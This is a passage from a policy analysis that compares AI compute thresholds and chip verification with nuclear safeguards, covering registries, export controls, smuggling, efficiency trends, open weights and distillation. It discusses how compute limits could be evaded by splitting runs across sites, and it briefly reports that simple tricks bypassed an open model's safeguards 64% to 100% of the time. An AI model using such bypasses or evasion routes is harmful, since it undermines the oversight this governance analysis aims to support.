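where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a common threshold in American proposals. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

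The number falls with newer chips. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, is a little more than twice as fast in the same 16-bit number format, and about twice as fast again in a shorter 8-bit format that developers can use for much of the work:

| Chip and format | Useful operations a second | Chips for $10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $4 \times 10^{14}$ | 29,000 |
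| B200, 16-bit | $9 \times 10^{14}$ | 12,900 |
| B200, 8-bit | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 6,400 |

All three rows assume the chips run at 40% of top speed. A limit on the number of chips would repeat the mistake of the 1972 missile agreement, which capped launchers while each launcher became more powerful. Most proposals avoid this by counting "H100-equivalents", just as the IAEA counts the uranium-235 in a stock rather than its total weight.

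Time makes a chip threshold harder to set. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb on any day, but a chip contributes to a model only while it runs. The closest nuclear equivalent to a training run is therefore the 5,000 units of separative work needed to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. A regime would have to set its chip quantity and its inspection schedule together. If inspectors came once a year, 7,900 hidden H100s could finish the same training run between visits. Finishing it between monthly visits, 30 days apart, would take about 96,000.

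The compute threshold is much less well founded than the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and they would forbid runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. That lowers the number of chips needed to reach the threshold a hundredfold, to 290 H100s running for 100 days. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's plutonium figure think it is too high by a factor of eight.

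At the higher threshold, the chips would be hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them need about 20 megawatts before cooling. A modern centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity a year needs about 29 kilowatts. But 290 chips need only 200 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a city.

### What an inspectorate would do

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency would certify each country's rules for AI developers, and countries without certified rules could not import leading chips. Countries would accept inspection in return for access to chips, much as they accept it under the nuclear treaty in return for access to peaceful technology.

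The first step would be to give every leading chip a unique identity at the factory and record it in a registry. Owners would then report each sale or move. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, suggests that the United States could already require such reports when controlled chips are exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner.

Auditors would visit data centers at random and compare the chips there with the registry. Chips can be counted one by one, like fuel assemblies, so auditors would avoid the measurement errors that occur at reprocessing plants. Suppose a site should hold 50,000 chips and its owner has secretly removed 500. By the sampling formula for sealed cans, auditors who pick 300 chips at random from the registry and look for them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would also need to confirm that nobody had borrowed chips from another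 site for the day or copied an identity onto a different chip.

Between visits, the chips could report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after $t$ seconds means that the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{300{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometers}$$

away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer proves nothing, since an ordinary network delay could cause it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that companies could add this feature through software in the near future, fairly cheaply. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's CSET favor combining it with a small number of physical inspections, according to their comparison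 of the two methods.

A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips that should be idle or doing declared work. A chip busy with an undeclared run might fail to answer in time, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the computation.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed how close 20 such mechanisms are to working. His ratings of the main ways to monitor use are:

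| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | usable now |
| Software that recognizes training from power, network and chip activity | usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Electricity monitoring | usable now for rough detection |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | needs engineering but no basic research |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | needs research and development |

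The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheater. He cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work began in 2027, secure metering would be widespread between 2032 and 2035.

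Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, although some would require major investment. Both conclusions can hold if states admit inspectors and monitoring equipment to their data centers while better chips are being developed. Whether they would is mostly a political question, and such access can end quickly, as it did in Iran.

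### From import rules to a halt

Belfield's plan would let companies continue to train larger models under supervision. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop such training. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Some existing models used more compute than the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

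The United States and China would lead the agreement, find the chips that already exist, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so the plan could start before on-chip meters are ready.

The 16-chip limit suits the ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP better than the approval threshold at $10^{22}$. Running at 40% of top speed in the 16-bit format, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP but only 18 days to pass $10^{22}$. A small laboratory could therefore do a run that legally needs approval on unmonitored equipment. With 8-bit arithmetic and better use of the chips, reaching $10^{24}$ would take about two years.

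*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the hardware itself. Under its "Compute Pause Button", chips would stop after a set number of operations or need a renewable license to keep running, and governments could also limit chip production. This would reduce the need for inspectors, but the researchers admit that some of the mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready.

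*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, is more cautious. It examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check, using methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It calls for joint research and testing before governments choose among these methods, and does not propose a treaty or a limit. That may suit the present better than a draft treaty would. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a new government dialogue on AI safety as a key result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but warns that the two countries are still competing over AI hardware.

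### American export controls in late 2026

Governments have tried harder to withhold chips than any of the other parts. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls do not depend on China's cooperation, as a safeguards agreement would, but their record shows how well a government can withhold and track chips.

US policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set chip quotas for many countries. The quotas were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, so that calculations on shorter numbers count for less. A typical quota was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.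 The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has more memory than an H100 but about the same speed. The conditions limit shipments to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive, and require buyers to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under this policy. That many chips could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 72 days.

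Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against this in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. By the earlier conversion, this is about 760 high-end chips. Running all year, 760 H100s would deliver almost $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

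The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), American law still allows sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

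Congress may soon require exported chips to have some means of revealing illegal diversion. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers are negotiating as part of the annual defense bill, would impose this requirement within a year of becoming law. One permitted method is periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners who know when auditors are coming could move chips beforehand.

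### Chips outside the count

A chip registry, like a nuclear material account, covers only what someone has entered in it. Smuggling has already created a large gap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as H100s, that is about 15 times the 29,000 needed for the $10^{26}$ run. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably supply almost half of China's AI compute.

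These figures are uncertain because outsiders must infer them from indirect evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records from both ends of one route, much as nuclear inspectors compare the sender's and receiver's records when material moves between plants. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $34,000 a chip, the gap would equal about 95,000 chips, but customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as the two agencies classifying goods differently.

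Electricity provides another check. Grunewald reports that a firm in Bangkok allegedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, and Thailand's data centers have a few hundred megawatts in total.

Even a direct count of chips can be inconclusive. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the number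 of diverted chips is still unknown.

A registry and independent auditors could probably have resolved that dispute quickly, because chips are discrete objects and 50,000 of them would be hard to lose track of. American officials have had to use cruder methods. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they hid tracking devices in some shipments. These trackers follow the package, so they are of little use once someone unpacks the chips.

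Chips sold before a registry began are a different problem, since most of their owners have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues would look for them with sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, electricity data and challenge inspections. The problem would shrink somewhat with time. If the world's total computing capacity doubled every year, the chips sold before registration would make up half of it after one year and about 3% after five. Old chips also fail eventually, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But the unregistered chips that still work can do as much as before, and their owners could train more capable models with them as the compute needed to reach a given capability fell.

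Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites. Eighteen sites with 16 H100s each would stay within the draft treaty's limit, and together they could reach the banned $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 100 days. The chips at each site would draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

The main obstacle to training a model across several sites is communication. A model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes in size and would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the sites had to exchange updates after each of 100,000 training steps, the transfers alone would take five years. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that small models lost little quality when separate groups of chips exchanged updates only every 500 steps. At that interval, the transfers would take less than four days. In 2024, the company Prime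 Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on chips in several countries, using about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Limited memory makes it harder to train larger models on 16 H100s. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 1,600 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have only 1,280. Developers can get around this limit with shorter number formats or chips with more memory.

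The new American rule covers scattered sites by adding together data centers that share work over a network. Scher and colleagues' proposal would need a similar provision, and inspectors would still have to find the sites. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 288 chips would cost $9 million. Inspectors might identify the buyer from purchase records if the chips were new, but not if the buyer had collected them before registration began.

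## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A lump of plutonium explodes only if it is large enough to keep most of its neutrons from escaping too soon. Designers can use less by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons back, but these methods can reduce the amount only so far. The IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium since 1977, and its critics would lower it no further than 1 kilogram.

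Nobody knows of a comparable lower limit for AI, and any such limit may be far below the compute developers use now. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, with a wide margin of error. A brain working at that rate would perform about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in its first 20 years, less than a hundredth of the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold in many American proposals. The comparison is loose because it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain, but it gives no reason to expect a lower limit near the current thresholds.

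### Measuring the fall

Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a score on a standard test, and compare how much compute developers used to reach it in different years. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores much higher on a broad multiple-choice exam than the company's GPT-3, from 2020, although both took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares such models and calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. People usually call this algorithmic progress, but better training data also contributes.

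Policy papers most often cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The researchers fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates fit the data. They also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

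Tests soon become too easy to compare models over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability $K$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha (K - D)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Among models built with the same methods, capability rose by 0.168 whenever the natural logarithm of training compute rose by 1. Among leading models, it also rose by 0.297 a year for reasons other than compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

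$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The 0.168 figure is the weak point. It comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the family.

In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft treaty with the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit, measured how quickly other developers catch up. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each test score. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Critics pointed out that results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. One critic attributed the result to two unusually inefficient models, but the median was still 16-fold after Scher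 removed both.

Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because latecomers can train on the outputs of better models. The speed of catching up matters more for a rule meant to stop a capability from spreading.

Experiments have given lower figures. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods. Most changes saved the same proportion of compute at every model size, and together these changes reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. The main exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the current type. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage comes to about 350-fold when extrapolated to 2023 compute levels. The researchers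 estimate that efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

Small users gain much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. For a run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of new methods may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. But the gains would be large at the thresholds in current laws, which are at least a billion times higher. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at around $10^{18}$ FLOP, while the conclusions are extrapolated up to $10^{23}$.

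Data may account for more of the gain than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the best public methods and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

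The rates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Epoch AI's review gives a guess of tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That seems a fair picture of the evidence. The compute needed is falling quickly, but nobody knows the rate well enough to write it into a treaty.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of

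$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A better model has a lower loss.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

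A developer can lower the loss with better methods, better data or a bigger training run. A chart of loss against release date doesn't separate these, so these slopes are not rates of algorithmic progress.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered the simpler explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The flat part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

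If gw is right, the steep part of the curve may not last. Either way, an uneven curve makes regulation harder. If efficiency also improves in jumps, a schedule that lowers a threshold by the same factor every year will be too strict in some years and too lax in others.

### How far a threshold drifts

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed for a given capability, and cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year.

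Higher spending, by contrast, makes the largest training runs bigger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their compute has grown about fivefold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a factor of 1.3, so most of the rest must come from spending, which would have to grow nearly fourfold a year.

Take a capability that first needed $10^{26}$ FLOP, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The table shows what happens at the different rates if the chips stay the same:

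| Fall per year | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for 100 days | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 6,600 | 10.1 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, 2024 study | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 3,200 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 800 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, overall guess | $10^{24}$ | 290 | 3.3 |
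| 16-fold | Scher, median | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 110 | 2.7 |

The last column uses the number of chips that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. It accounts only for arithmetic, and a large model might not fit in the memory of 16 chips.

At the threefold rate, a law that still applied only above $10^{26}$ FLOP after two years would not cover anyone who rebuilt the capability with 3,200 chips. The hardware for the original run cost roughly \$900 million, at about \$31,000 a chip. Two years later, 3,200 of the same chips would cost \$100 million, or about \$60 million if chips had also become cheaper at the usual rate.

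Regulators could lower the threshold as the compute needed falls. After five years it would be about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which 120 H100s can do in 100 days. A university or a medium-sized company could own that many for harmless purposes. If the IAEA's figure for plutonium had fallen at the same rate, it would have gone from 8 kilograms to 33 grams in five years, and inspectors would have had to account for laboratory samples.

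### Compute spent after pretraining

Early thresholds were based on the assumption that a model's capability depended mainly on one large pretraining run. Developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards correct solutions. They also let finished models run longer on each question, which uses more compute at inference.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A comment under the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that xAI used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in Grok 4. If so, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss nearly half of the model's training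 compute.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than pretraining. The model spends most of this stage generating attempts at problems, and the chips exchange updates less often than in pretraining, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. Slow connections, the main obstacle to training across sites, therefore hinder it less.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference. One of its four measures showed no change. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have been training models for.

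Inference causes a different problem, because much of it happens after the model has been trained and legally classified. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on certain science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. On those tests, a model trained with just under $10^{25}$ FLOP could match a conventional one trained with nearly $10^{26}$, although each answer would take more compute.

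Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that inference scaling could break the training-threshold approach. He adds that many ways of using more inference eventually stop benefiting from extra compute. As a possible fix, he suggests two thresholds. One would cover any model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP of pretraining, and a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, would cover models trained further to benefit from long inference.

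*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes combining the two kinds of compute in one measure:

$$S = w_1 \log C_{\text{training}} + w_2 \log C_{\text{inference}}$$

If the measure weights training and inference equally, ten times more inference makes up for ten times less training. But a model has no fixed amount of inference. One user may spend a cent on a question and another a thousand dollars, so a regulator who used this measure would have to limit how people run a model as well as how developers train it.

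### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and other work on the model before release. The threshold was still in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which found that none of the compute thresholds it examined attaches a duty to inference.

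Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for doing so. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous.

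California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for reporting by developers. It also required reports on clusters faster than $10^{20}$ operations a second, and let the Commerce Department revise both figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the power to revise them never had any effect.

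These procedures are quick by the standards of arms control. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 600 days to add the Novichoks to their list. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a compute threshold would be six times too high after that long. Deciding which way to move the threshold is harder. Safety is a reason to lower it as existing capabilities come to need less compute. But training runs are also growing, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, and those companies have reason to ask for a higher one. American officials faced similar pressure over computer exports and kept raising the limit.

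Proposals for international agreements differ even more than the laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban training above a specific amount of compute, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, a gap of more than six years of progress at the threefold rate. The draft treaty with the lowest limit would separately ban post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, which would cover some of the reinforcement learning that a limit on pretraining misses. Two others would cap a cluster's speed, at $10^{19}$ or $10^{20}$ operations a second. The lower cap equals about 10,000 H100s at top speed, and it would restrict inference as well as training, since the same chips are used for both.

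Pachocki suggests limits based on loss instead of compute. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would not go out of date when algorithms improve, because loss measures the pretrained model and not the work that went into it. However, outsiders cannot estimate a model's loss from its chips or electricity use, and companies' figures are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. In reply, Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published the company's losses and welcomed shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety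 problems of its own.

### How much time a moving threshold buys

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and reply that the newest capabilities still appear first in the largest training runs. A threshold that rises as those runs grow would cover the developers likely to produce something new and dangerous. It would give governments some time before new capabilities spread, though it would not keep older ones scarce.

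The amount of time depends on where the threshold sits. Suppose the largest run uses $r$ times the threshold, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor $a$ each year, and regulators raise the threshold by a factor $g$ each year. An unsupervised developer can reach the leader's capability after

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln a + \ln g} \text{ years}$$

A threshold is set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If the threshold stays fixed, a developer could match that run's capability while staying below the threshold after about 25 months. If regulators raise the threshold fivefold a year to follow the largest runs, the time shrinks to about 10 months. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the two figures are 12 months and 7 months. Setting the moving threshold at a hundredth of the largest run would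 double the time, but the rule would cover many more companies.

The most capable model is not always the one trained with the most compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. A threshold just below the largest training run could therefore miss the most capable model, which is another reason to set it much lower.

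A ban on larger training runs would instead gain time by slowing the leaders. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. With training compute held fixed, they would still improve by about 0.3 units a year, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take roughly two years instead of one.

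Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a bigger effect. If the best new methods show their value only at large scale, developers who cannot train large models will discover fewer of these methods. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI may soon automate much of the research behind better algorithms. The compute needed for a given capability could then fall faster than it has so far, even under a ban.

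Ten months could be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws a new model can find before less careful developers have a model that finds them too. That much time is much less useful against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as an engineered disease with no vaccine.

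## Copied models, missing balances and mixed uses

Ten plutonium bombs require about ten times as much plutonium as one, and a state has to make or steal all of it. But once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the weights as often as it likes, so a limit on training stops working for any model whose weights get out.

Anyone can also copy the design of a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. Much more information has become public since then, but it has rarely been enough to build a weapon, because a design does not supply the fissile material. A file of model weights is closer to the finished weapon than to the design. Hatz reports that even researchers who favor controlling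 chips see no direct nuclear parallel to releasing weights.

### Open weights and the chips to run them

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best of these open-weight models with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

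How far open-weight models trail the leading models depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a lag of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing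 model than these figures suggest.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that anyone could now download a model with similar abilities. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's independent measurement gives a similar delay. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that there was little point in debating who should have access to such a model once open ones caught up.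 This argument seems too strong if defenders spent those months fixing the flaws they had found.

Supporters of chip controls reply that running a model takes chips too. A model with 100 billion weights needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, a million copies need

$$10^6 \times 50 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 10^{19} \text{ operations a second}$$

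or 25,000 H100s at 40% of top speed, nearly as many as the training run. A country with few chips could download the best open model and still be unable to run it on that scale. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

This reply works for harms that take a huge number of copies, such as automating a whole weapons program, but not for harms that take only a few. By the same arithmetic, the 16 H100s that the strictest draft treaty would leave unmonitored could run about 640 copies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1,000 pays for about 21 chip-days, whereas a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 2.9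 million. *Open-weight models* also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

A treaty could also forbid developers to release the weights of large models. The leading open-weight developers need thousands of chips themselves, so inspectors could find them. But the ban would have to hold everywhere, since one release is enough and nobody can recall it. If ten developers each had a 5% chance per year of releasing or losing their weights, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year is

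$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A model's size gives some protection against theft. If a company lets only one megabit per second leave the computers that hold a 200-gigabyte model, a thief needs more than 18 days to extract it. That rate is still enough to send text answers to hundreds of users at once. Someone who can carry a drive out of the building avoids the limit.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, used more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to show how common the practice has become in Chinese industry.

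In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. That model has 72 billion weights. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, the extra training took

$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5.4 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

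which is about 16 hours of work for a single H100. No compute threshold in any current law or proposal would catch that. However, Alibaba had already trained the student on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The answers from o1 improved a model that had needed a great many chips to begin with.

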